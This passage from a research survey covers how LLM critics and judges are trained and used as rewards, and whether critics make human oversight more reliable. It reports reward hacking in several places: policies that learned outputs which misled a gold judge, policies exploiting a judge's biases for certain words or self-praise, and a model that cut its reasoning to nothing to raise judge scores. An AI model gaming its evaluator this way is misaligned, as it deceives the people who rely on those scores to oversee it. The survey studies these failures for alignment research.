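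Yu and colleagues retrained their Llama-3-8B critic with different judges. The weakest judge, with 54% accuracy on RewardBench, produced a critic with a utility of 77.5%. Five judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, including the untrained critic itself, all produced critics with utilities between 82.6% and 84.7%, and the most accurate judge didn't produce the best critic. This suggests that random errors largely average out once a judge is reasonably good. The results can't rule out a shared bias, because GPT-4 measured the utility every time and may have the same biases as the judges used in training.

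In an experiment on news summaries, Xi and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model to score the summaries during training and in the final test, which made the evaluation fully circular. Average scores rose from 19.7 without a critic to 20.8 with the trained critic, and the critic's own ratings moved much closer to the reward model's. Successful training on a proxy reward should produce both results whether or not the summaries improved.

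In the closest experiment with a known bias, the trained policies wrote answers rather than critiques. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) biased a judge towards certain words, formats, tones or self-praise. When the judge favoured certain words or self-praise, the biased reward kept rising on both datasets while an unbiased reward levelled off or fell. In two other cases the policy didn't exploit the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the favoured feature by chance. A critic could remove that obstacle by recommending the feature.

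To check their reward, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 refinements. It agreed with the original judge on 77.9% of the pairs that neither model scored as a tie. But these refinements used critiques from an untrained model, so the test doesn't show whether the judges would still agree once a critic had been trained to raise one judge's scores. Three students also compared answers to 50 writing prompts from the original model and a model trained on refinements from the TAIScore critic. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model's answer on 42 prompts and the original's on three. The students didn't compare the trained model with one trained using the simpler reward for better refinements, so the evidence for TAIScore's advantage over that reward comes only from automatic evaluators.

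## Judges trained to match preference labels

To train a critic, developers need a way to score its critiques. A judge also gives a verdict, which developers can check against preference labels they already have. They can therefore use reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes its reasons before its verdict, without anyone rating the reasons. This keeps training costs low, but it leaves the reasons unchecked.

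### Reward models that read or write critiques

Early versions kept the single score but gave the reward model more information to base it on. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models criticise each answer's correctness, style and compliance with instructions. The reward model took the critique as input along with the question and the answer. High-quality critiques made reward models more accurate and let them learn from fewer human labels. But these reward models couldn't write critiques themselves, so every score needed a second model, whose mistakes became part of the reward model's input.

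Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained one model to do both jobs. Their method, Critic-RM, has three steps:

1. A language model writes several critiques of each answer in a preference pair and gives a provisional score with each.
2. The team keep only the critiques whose scores agree with the human label, then improve this set by summarising or ranking the critiques.
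3. The model first learns mainly to write such critiques. Training then shifts gradually towards predicting a reward from the answer and the critique together.

If people preferred answer A to answer B, the filter keeps a critique that gives A 8 and B 6 but drops one that gives A 5 and B 7. This needs no extra human work, but the filter checks only the scores, so a critique that scores A higher for an invented reason also passes. Critic-RM was 3.7–7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges.

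*MM-RLHF* (2025) applied the idea to models that answer questions about images and video. Its reward model also writes a critique before it gives a score.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning removes the need for example critiques. The judge reads a question and two answers, reasons in writing, and chooses one. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

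Three papers published in spring 2025 describe judges trained this way with GRPO: *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| | DeepSeek-GRM | RM-R1 | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion (main version) | 7 to 32 billion | 8 and 70 billion |
| Text before the verdict | Principles for judging this question, then a critique | Its own solution to a maths or coding question, or weighted criteria for a chat | Free reasoning |
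| Verdict | A score from 1 to 10 for each answer | A or B | A or B, or a score for each answer |
| Preparation | Imitates judgements that matched the label | Imitates 8,700 explanations by stronger models, or starts from a reasoning model | None |
| Pairs for reinforcement learning | 237,000 | Under 100,000, from existing datasets | 22,000, each with a deliberately worse answer |

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 receive a reward of −1 instead of 0 for a wrong verdict. After GRPO's normalisation, both versions of the reward give the same advantages. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts, scores nevertheless fell six points on one test and rose three points on another. The tests had only 205 and 350 pairs, so these differences may be due to chance.

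### What the reasons add

Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 9,000 examples, once with explanations and once with only the verdicts. The version trained with explanations averaged 79.2% across three benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for the version trained without them. Reinforcement learning on the full data then raised the reasoning judge to 81.2%, while training on the verdicts alone reached 77.4%. Most of this final gap came from the RMB benchmark. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 91.4% and the verdict-only judge scored 90.9%.

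The best RM-R1 judge averaged 81.5%, while the best conventional reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%. The judge did especially well on mathematics, where it works out its own solution before evaluating the two answers. It got 91.8% of RM-Bench's maths pairs right, up from a previous best of 73%.

DeepSeek-GRM had a smaller advantage, averaging 69.9% across four sets of tests, compared with 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. Liu and colleagues built the reward model from the same base model, with all the training data it could use. The judge did better on RewardBench (86.0% to 81.7%), but the reward model was better at predicting real users' preferences (68.3% to 64.7%). The reward model also led by seven points on answers that a program or a known solution could check, so written reasons don't guarantee better judgements even on questions with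 right answers.

Combining several attempts can also make a judge more accurate, while a conventional reward model returns the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM writes new principles on each attempt. Adding up its scores from 32 attempts raised its average to 71.0%, and using only the half that a second reward model rated highest raised it to 72.8%. That second model was trained only to predict which attempts gave the right verdict, so it doesn't directly check their reasons either.

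J1 also dealt with position bias, the tendency to change a verdict when the answers swap places. Even after training on both orders, the 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of one benchmark's pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues then rewarded the judge only when it was right in both orders. This cut the changed verdicts to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. A version that scored each answer separately, so that order couldn't affect the scores, reached 53.8%, but it gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs.

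### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at a pair, and five choose the preferred answer. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each of the five gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the other three gets −1.29. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if one of the five rests on a false critique, that critique becomes more likely too. A faulty derivation in mathematics rarely reaches the right number by luck, but a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing.

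Some of these errors cancel out. If sound critiques lead to the right verdict 90% of the time and false ones 50%, training will favour sound critiques overall. But if the judge chooses an answer from a general impression and then writes reasons to fit, sound and false critiques may accompany right verdicts equally often, and the reward then won't favour sound ones. The reward also provides no training signal when all eight verdicts are right, even if some of the reasons are poor, because every advantage is zero. Requiring the right verdict in both orders means lucky guesses are rewarded less often, since two independent guesses are both right only 25% of the time.

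Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning chose a long, bare list of symptoms because it was comprehensive and well organised. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer, which matched the label. One of its reasons was that the list included vision loss, which it classed as untypical of the disease. But vision loss is a known complication, because sickled cells can block blood vessels in the eye. The judge would have earned full reward for a verdict that rested partly on a misleading criticism.

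Rewarding a judge's verdicts can also improve its explanations. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare recordings of speech, using a reward that did not score its explanations. People then compared its explanations from before and after reinforcement learning, in cases where the verdict was the same. They found the later explanation better supported by the audio in 11 of 28 judgements and the earlier one in 1, and saw no meaningful difference in 16. The sample is small, and these judges can also write persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts.

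### Learning from written rationales

Three methods from autumn 2026 supervise the reasons as well. The first uses the sentence or two that annotators often write about why they preferred an answer. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, give this rationale to a copy of the judge, called the teacher, but not to the judge itself. The judge writes its judgement, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each next token in that text, and training moves the judge's probabilities towards the teacher's.

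This gives the judge feedback at the point where it chooses its criteria, instead of one reward for the whole text. In one story-writing example, the judge gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as its next criterion. The human rationale had emphasised verifiable facts, so the teacher shifted probability to alternatives such as correctness and fidelity. In a sample of judgements, the names of criteria were 0.4% of the tokens but accounted for 11.1% of the total difference between judge and teacher.

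The team found that some tokens are more useful for training the judge than others. They ignore the 70% of tokens where the rationale most increases the teacher's certainty, because they think training on these makes the judge memorise a particular wording. The remaining tokens include those where the rationale makes the teacher spread its probability over more alternatives.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge averaged 82.5% on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 when it learned only from the selected tokens, compared with 80.2% when it learned from every token and 80.3% when it was trained on verdicts with a variant of GRPO. Hong and colleagues tried four settings on the same benchmarks, so the best result may be slightly inflated.

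The gains were largest where the choice of criteria matters. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 80.5% on chat and from 71.8% to 79.2% on factuality. On RewardBench 2, however, accuracy fell by about three points in mathematics and four in safety. The method trains a judge in what to look for but doesn't check whether the finished critique is true.

### Extending a few critiques to many labels

EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, does check the critique. It uses 12,000 human critiques to learn which key points a good critique should make. Its other 48,000 training pairs have only preference labels, so a second model, the rubric generator, proposes their key points.

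The labels also help to train this generator. The judge writes several critiques of each pair, and the generator earns more reward if critiques with the right verdict score higher against its key points than those with the wrong one. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge, EnGRICH averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks. The average was 66.7% when the generator was frozen after its initial training, and 67.4% when the judge learned from the 48,000 pairs only through their labels, as in ordinary training on verdicts.

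A wrong verdict earns the judge 0, and a right one earns

$$1 + \lambda q$$

where q is the critique's score from 0 to 1 and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 0.5 and five of eight verdicts are right. Four of those have critiques that score 0.8, and the fifth has a critique that scores 0. The rewards are 1.4 for the four, 1 for the fifth and 0 for the three wrong verdicts, with a mean of 0.825. EnGRICH doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.575, +0.175 and −0.825. The worthless critique still becomes more likely, but by less than the good ones.

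If all eight verdicts are right but one comes with the worthless critique, that response's advantage is −0.35, so the judge learns to avoid that critique. The judge can therefore learn to give better reasons by training on easy pairs, from which it would learn nothing if only its verdicts were rewarded.

When every verdict is wrong, EnGRICH shows the judge which key points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the label. If the judge then reaches the right verdict, the new attempt replaces the old one. Removing this step lowered the average to 69.3%.

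The generator can also inherit errors from the labels. If people mistakenly preferred longer answers, key points that favor thoroughness would help separate verdicts that match the labels from those that don't, and the generator would be rewarded for proposing them.

### Decision certificates

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, supervise the reasons without any human explanations. Their method, DeCert, treats a judge's reasoning as a certificate that should justify its verdict. Language models break the reasoning into separate claims and help to score it in three ways:

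- **Soundness:** Does the evidence support each claim, and does each conclusion follow? A claim can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
- **Coverage:** Does the reasoning address the important differences between the answers? A model lists these without seeing the judge's reasoning or verdict.
- **Decision support:** Are the verified claims enough to justify the verdict?

DeCert computes decision support by assuming the worst about anything the judge hasn't established. For code, it weights correctness at 0.40, following instructions at 0.25, completeness at 0.20 and clarity at 0.15. Suppose the judge chooses A and proves only that A is more correct. In the worst case, B is better in every other way, so the support for A is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. DeCert rescales this from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], which gives 0.40. If the judge also shows that A follows the instructions better, the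 score rises to 0.65. This scoring discourages hasty verdicts, but it also penalizes a judge that finds a fatal bug and reasonably stops there.

The overall quality score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average would be 0.63, so high scores in two areas can't make up for a serious failure in the third.

DeCert uses imitation and DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o writes three judgements and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model writes five. A judgement with the right verdict always ranks above one with the wrong verdict. If all eight verdicts are right, the judgements with the best and worst reasons still form a training pair when the reasons differ enough in quality. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs came from such cases.

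The resulting judges respond better to evidence. Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact. After training, a Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. On a separate test against human checklists of reasons, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.26, which is still a weak match. Language models do much of the checking during training, so the judge can learn to miss the same things they miss. The team also caution that the judge's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

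All three methods improved accuracy by about two to four points over training on verdicts alone. The benchmarks differ, so scores can be compared only within each row.

| Method | What supervises the reasons | Judge | Verdicts only (%) | Reasons too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rationales | One or two sentences from the annotator | Qwen3, 4B | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| Learning from rationales | One or two sentences from the annotator | Qwen3, 30B | 80.3 | 82.5 |
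| EnGRICH | Key points learned from human critiques | Gemma 3, 12B | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| DeCert | Automated checks of each claim | Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| DeCert | Automated checks of each claim | Qwen3, 8B | 60.9 | 64.1 |

### Where the labels come from

A judge trained on human labels inherits people's oversights and disagreements. A forced choice between two equally good answers is nearly random, but training still rewards the judge for defending the winner. For SpeechCritic, Huo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 3.9 points where three listeners had agreed on the better recording, but did not improve it where they had split two to one.

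Human datasets can also contain duplicates. Hong and colleagues removed ties and multilingual examples from HelpSteer3's preference data and found that about 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates. Of 1,553 distinct validation examples, about 918 also appeared in the training set. EnGRICH and DeCert both used HelpSteer3 for training and for some of their tests. Unless the teams removed the duplicates, those test results may partly reflect memorization, although both methods also did better on other benchmarks.

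Labels from a stronger model are cheaper and more uniform, but they pass on that model's biases. Huo and colleagues asked people to compare recordings on qualities such as emotion and timing, and the listeners called 55.1% of the comparisons ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro called only 19.8% ties, so a judge trained on its labels would learn to report differences that most listeners don't hear. The team used 315 human-labelled comparisons to find which acoustic measurements predicted people's choices, then gave Gemini those predictions as hints. Gemini's agreement with people on the separate qualities rose by 6.3 points, and its rate of ties moved 10.4 points closer to theirs. Its accuracy on the overall winner didn't measurably change.

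Strong models can also pass on bad reasoning when given the label in advance. For RM-R1, models such as o3 explained why the preferred answer was better, so they could justify a mistaken label as readily as a correct one. Liu and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek-GRM sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques when given the right answer in advance, especially on reasoning tasks.

A reward model can label any number of pairs, but its scores reflect only what it learned from its own training labels. If it agrees with people on 75% of pairs, a judge that copies it perfectly will also agree with them on 75%. A judge may average out the reward model's random mistakes, but it can learn a consistent bias towards long answers as if that bias were a real preference. It may then justify this bias in writing by praising the longer answer as "more comprehensive", which makes the error harder to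 notice than in a score alone.

Developers can also construct the labels, as Whitehouse and colleagues did for J1. For 17,000 pairs, a language model altered the user's request and answered the altered version to produce a worse answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. These labels avoid human disagreement, but the judge learns about the kinds of flaw that the procedure creates. An answer to the altered request may also be the better one.

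None of these projects trained the same judge on the same pairs while changing only who labelled them, so none isolates the effect of the labels. J1 scored 69.6% on a benchmark where DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2%. J1's developers partly credit their constructed data for the higher score, but their judge had 70 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-GRM's 27 billion.

J1's training raised the larger judge's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on answers with a checkable result, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on real users' preferences. This suggests that training on constructed flaws improved its judgment of correctness more than its judgment of what users prefer, but the 8-billion-parameter judge gained about four points on both. Disagreement among the users may have left the larger judge little room to improve, since even DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, matched only 68.0% of their preferences.

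## Trained judges as the reward for other models

Developers usually compare judges by how often their verdicts match preference labels. When a judge provides the reward for another model, it matters more whether training against the judge improves that model's answers. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that agreement with labels predicts this poorly.

### Small copies of a gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiment. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained policies using the smaller judges as the reward, and had the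 gold judge score the policies' answers.

Some of the small judges learned to give a score at once. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, then trained with GRPO on the reward

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the small judge's. The largest possible error is 9, so dividing by 81 keeps the reward between 0 and 1. An invalid score earns −1. If the gold score is 7, a judge that says 6 earns 0.99 and one that says 4 earns 0.89. Squaring makes large errors expensive, so a judge that considers 3 and 9 equally likely does best by answering 6. In practice, this stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly. It cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

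The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts the judges hadn't seen. Each answer's reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. A judge that gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% would give a reward of 7.4. A reasoning judge needed 32 GPUs, as many as the policy, and a full run with one took about five days.

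Judges that answered immediately led to overoptimisation at every size. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall in gold scores and raised their peak. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, KL penalties of four different strengths didn't prevent the fall either.

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges received much higher scores from the gold judge. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But the researchers inspected the answers and found that the policies got these scores with outputs that misled the gold judge.

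The policies had therefore optimized the gold score too, although none trained on it directly. This likely happened because the reasoning judges copied the gold judge closely enough to share its weaknesses. The experiment shows which small judges can replace the gold judge, but a higher gold score doesn't mean the answers improved.

### Equal agreement, different results

Liu's team varied the judges to find out what made the difference. They measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

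| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers at once | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, answers at once, using the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasons, trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stay low or fall |
| 8B, reasons, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stay low or fall |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Clear overoptimisation |
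| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below those for long reasoning |
| 4B, full training and long reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, full training and long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Three of these judges have agreement scores within 0.1 points of each other, at about 86, but they led to three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement of all still led to overoptimisation, even though the gold judge had written it a list of criteria for every prompt.

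Imitating the gold judge's reasoning was essential. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter judge lost less than one point of agreement, but policies trained against it could no longer score highly with the gold judge. Longer reasoning also helped, although the judge with short reasoning had 125,000 training examples and the others had about 165,000. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast with judges that chose between two answers. The judge with reasoning matched 94.8% of the gold judge's choices and the one without matched 90.0%, but only policies trained against the judge with reasoning scored highly with the gold judge.

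The agreement test missed these differences at least partly because, like RewardBench 2, it used answers from existing models rather than from policies trained against the judges. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 went with less improvement in the policy, as measured by a separate reward model. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a better predictor of improvement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark, which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO better than other benchmarks. A fixed test can therefore be informative if it resembles the intended use.

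### Accurate verdicts that teach little

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the judge models the same and changed only how they gave their verdicts. The judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, checked medical and scientific answers against lists of weighted criteria. An answer's reward was the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total of all positive weights. The researchers trained two small Qwen policies against each judge, and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on four test sets, giving 16 comparisons for each change.

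Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 led to better policies in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, when measured against the consensus of three stronger models. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because a rating one point off counts as 90% correct, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

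Ratings probably helped because they produce fewer ties. With five equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow only six different rewards. Two answers that each meet three criteria both get 0.6, so GRPO can't learn which is better, even if the judge is right about every criterion. Ratings might give them 0.64 and 0.58. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

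The overall result is weak, since at least ten of 16 comparisons would favour ratings 23% of the time by chance alone. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more convincing, but its eight comparisons aren't independent because they share policies and training data.

Zhang's team also changed the order of the judge's output. Developers usually ask for the critique first, so that it can inform the verdict. But asking for the verdict first produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the 3-billion-parameter judge. The team suggests that a weak judge may write a false critique and then give a verdict to match. Here, the order that tended to train better policies also tended to produce better judgements. Accuracy was highest with the verdict first in five of eight settings, and in seven of eight the critique supported its verdict more often than when the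 critique came first.

The critique can't explain this advantage, because Qwen2.5-3B generates text from left to right and has already given its verdict when the critique begins. A judge that gives only a verdict should do about as well, apart from the effect of slightly different instructions. It did on one science test, where the policy scored 30.2% with the critique first, 34.0% with only a verdict and 34.6% with the verdict first. On a medical test, however, the verdict alone did worse than both other formats, so some of the differences may be due to the wording of the instructions or chance.

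The advantage also didn't clearly extend to a larger policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, putting the verdict first raised scores on three of four test sets by less than a point each, but lowered the score on the fourth by 3.5 points. These findings don't contradict Liu's, because Zhang's judges had no special training and gave brief explanations, while Liu's best judges had learned from a stronger model to reason at length.

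Checking all the criteria in a single call saves computation, but it can remove much of the training signal. With a single call on science questions, the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one policy trained with the smaller judge, and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other.

Judges were more dependable when used to choose among finished answers. When a judge picked the best of several answers from a frozen policy, its choice scored higher than a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. A frozen policy can't adapt to the judge's mistakes. However, this was an easy test because the judge and the final grader used the same criteria.

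### Confidence as a reward

Developers can also get a finer reward from a judge's confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 26-billion-parameter judge made by their company, FuturixAI. It outputs a probability that an answer is correct, without writing any text. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, averaged the two probabilities to get p, and calculated the reward

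$$r = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The constants a and b were chosen to make the probabilities match how often the judge was right on 1,024 labelled maths answers from other models. With a at about 1.04 and b at about −0.56, a probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

Because r always increases with p, this adjustment changes only the size of the gap between two answers' rewards, not which answer scores higher. The size matters because the team used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the judge has less influence on the policy when it is uncertain. Two answers with rewards of 0.52 and 0.48 have advantages of only ±0.02, while rewards of 0.95 and 0.05 give ±0.45. Ordinary GRPO would give both pairs advantages of ±1.

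Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on competition maths, changing only the reward:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Standard judge with the same base model | 75.5 |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The random reward is a control, because Qwen models have sometimes improved at maths even with a meaningless reward. Here it made almost no difference, so the larger gains came from the information the judges provided. As a reward, FuturixAI's judge worked as well as the answer key, without access to any correct answers.

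The experiment doesn't show that calibration caused the gain, because the standard judge's probabilities had the same kind of adjustment and no policy trained on unadjusted ones. FuturixAI's judge was better calibrated during training, with an average error of 0.074 compared with the standard judge's 0.141. But the resulting policies differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1. The better judge made so little difference partly because in 57% of groups the answers were all right or all wrong, which left no correct ranking to learn.

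Good calibration also didn't carry over to harder problems. When the team trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key on the same problems, though that gap could be due to chance. The judge was overconfident on code too. Before the adjustment, only 74% of the programs it gave a more than 90% chance of being correct actually were.

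Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of overoptimisation, but their runs were short, and the sharpest change in Liu's experiment came only after 700 steps. They were also testing their own company's model, with one run per reward and only on maths.

### A strong judge that damaged translation

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues at the Indian company Gnani.AI describe a more serious mismatch in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). They built a 26-billion-parameter judge to train a model that works in English and eight Indian languages. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a 235-billion-parameter judge, and its lead was largest on the benchmark's hard pairs.

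Training against this judge raised the model's score by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But in translation into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The model often copied the Indian-language source text instead of translating it. A separate reward term for using a consistent script didn't prevent this. The company did not release this version.

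The model also lost 24 to 38 points on tests that ask for a short extract from a passage, partly because of how these tests are scored. Its answers contained the right words about as often as before, but it now put them in a full sentence, and the metric penalises extra words. Copying the source text is a real failure, because the user gets no translation.

RM-Bench couldn't have revealed either problem, because it tests how well a judge chooses between existing answers, not what a policy will stop doing once it trains against that judge. The judge's labels for Indian languages also came from another model, and the team hadn't checked the judge's verdicts against the preferences of people who speak those languages.

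A policy can also change in ways that its judge cannot detect. This judge received only the final answers, so the team added a bonus for short reasoning. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. Setting a target length also worked badly, lowering the score on a maths competition test by more than 25 points. The team eventually penalised only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

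Raj and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training the model to match the token probabilities of its earlier version. This recovered 81% of the losses across six benchmarks and kept about three-quarters of the programming gain. The training prompts contained only maths and multiple-choice questions, which suggests the model had kept the ability to translate and extract text but had stopped using it properly.

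### What a test of a judge must include

Measuring agreement with labels is still a useful first step, because it takes little effort and can rule out poor judges. The judge with the lowest agreement in Liu's table was also a poor reward. Developers should test the judge on answers like those the policy will write, count ties as well as mistakes, and apply the limits the judge will have in training. A limit of 4,096 tokens lowered the accuracy of Gnani.AI's judge on another benchmark from 88.3% to 83.7%, because it cut off some judgements before the verdict.

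After a judge passes its initial tests, developers need to try it as a reward in a training run about as long as the real one. They can compare the resulting policy with policies trained on a random reward and, where one exists, an answer key. During the trial, they should independently label samples of the policy's latest answers to check whether the judge still ranks them correctly and whether its scores are rising faster than the answers' quality.

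The final evaluation can't rely on the judge that gave the rewards. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about scientific documents. Its score on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but gpt-oss-20b provided both the rewards and this score. The team acknowledge that such a result doesn't rule out the model having exploited the judge. The model also improved by an average of 5.1 points on four benchmarks with known answers. This is better evidence of a real gain, although it comes from a single run.

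Checking against known answers can also mislead if the checking program expects a particular format. Gnani.AI's released model, whose training rewards came from a program instead of the judge, improved from 51.0% to 85.8% on a set of maths problems. The team could reproduce 94% of that gain just by changing how often the model put its final answer in the required box. Developers therefore need to track format, language and length separately from accuracy, including on tasks the judge never scores.

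For open-ended answers, adding a second language model as a judge isn't enough. One of Liu's policies also got very high scores on a public benchmark with different prompts, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the policy's training. People have to read a sample of the trained policy's answers, as Liu's team did, even when every automatic score is rising.

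## Whether critics make human feedback more reliable

The main argument for critics is that they let people supervise work they couldn't judge well alone. It goes back to recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Developers first train a model on a task that people can evaluate unaided. That model then helps people evaluate a second model on a harder task, as a critic would, the second helps with a third, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes fantasy novels. Judging every draft would take people too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop.

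Leike's team compare the chain to a proof by induction, which works only if each step holds. They leave open whether one assistant's mistakes cause larger ones in the next model, or whether training can reduce them. They also warn that people have to evaluate every aspect of the work, because training can push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction.

For critics trained on a learned score, the argument has five premises:

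1. Checking a critique is easier than checking the answer.
2. A reward model can learn which critiques are sound.
3. A critic trained on that score stays truthful instead of becoming merely persuasive.
4. People judge answers better when they have critiques.
5. Better judgements produce better models.

### Checking a critique

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. A critique with good evidence is also easier to check than to produce. If it reports that a function wrongly opens "/safedir_old/keys.txt", a labeller can test the claim by running the function once, however long the flaw took to find.

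The advantage disappears when the critic reports no problems. A valid trip through a network proves that one exists, but nobody knows an equally short way to prove that none exists. Similarly, a labeller who receives no criticism has no evidence to check but still has to decide whether the answer is sound.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people evaluate difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and that better labelling procedures can't fully solve this. Critiques of such work may be just as hard to judge as the work itself. Saunders's labellers agreed with one another about critiques no more often than about answers.

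One reply is to add another level, so that people judge a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped in experiments with people, perhaps because each level moves attention from specific details to general principles. But a labeller can't use general principles to settle a dispute that depends on a detail, such as whether a particular symlink leads outside "/safedir".

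Code review offers more practical support. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems that programmers had confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation that a model needs to write code. With less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also included only problems that people had already recognised, which are probably easier to check.

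### Scoring critiques

There is good evidence that a reward model can learn something about the quality of critiques. CriticGPT's reward model helped produce critiques that people preferred, and Shao's team trained a similar model to recognise invented flaws in proofs. It is harder to establish whether preference labels teach a reward model to score the right critiques highly.

An example from Casper and colleagues shows how comparisons can go wrong, and it applies well to critiques. Suppose one critique makes a trivial but obvious complaint, worth 1 point, and another identifies a serious flaw, worth 10 points. If 60% of labellers wrongly think the second critique is mistaken and prefer the first, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the trivial complaint 0.41 points higher, and training moves the critic towards trivial complaints.

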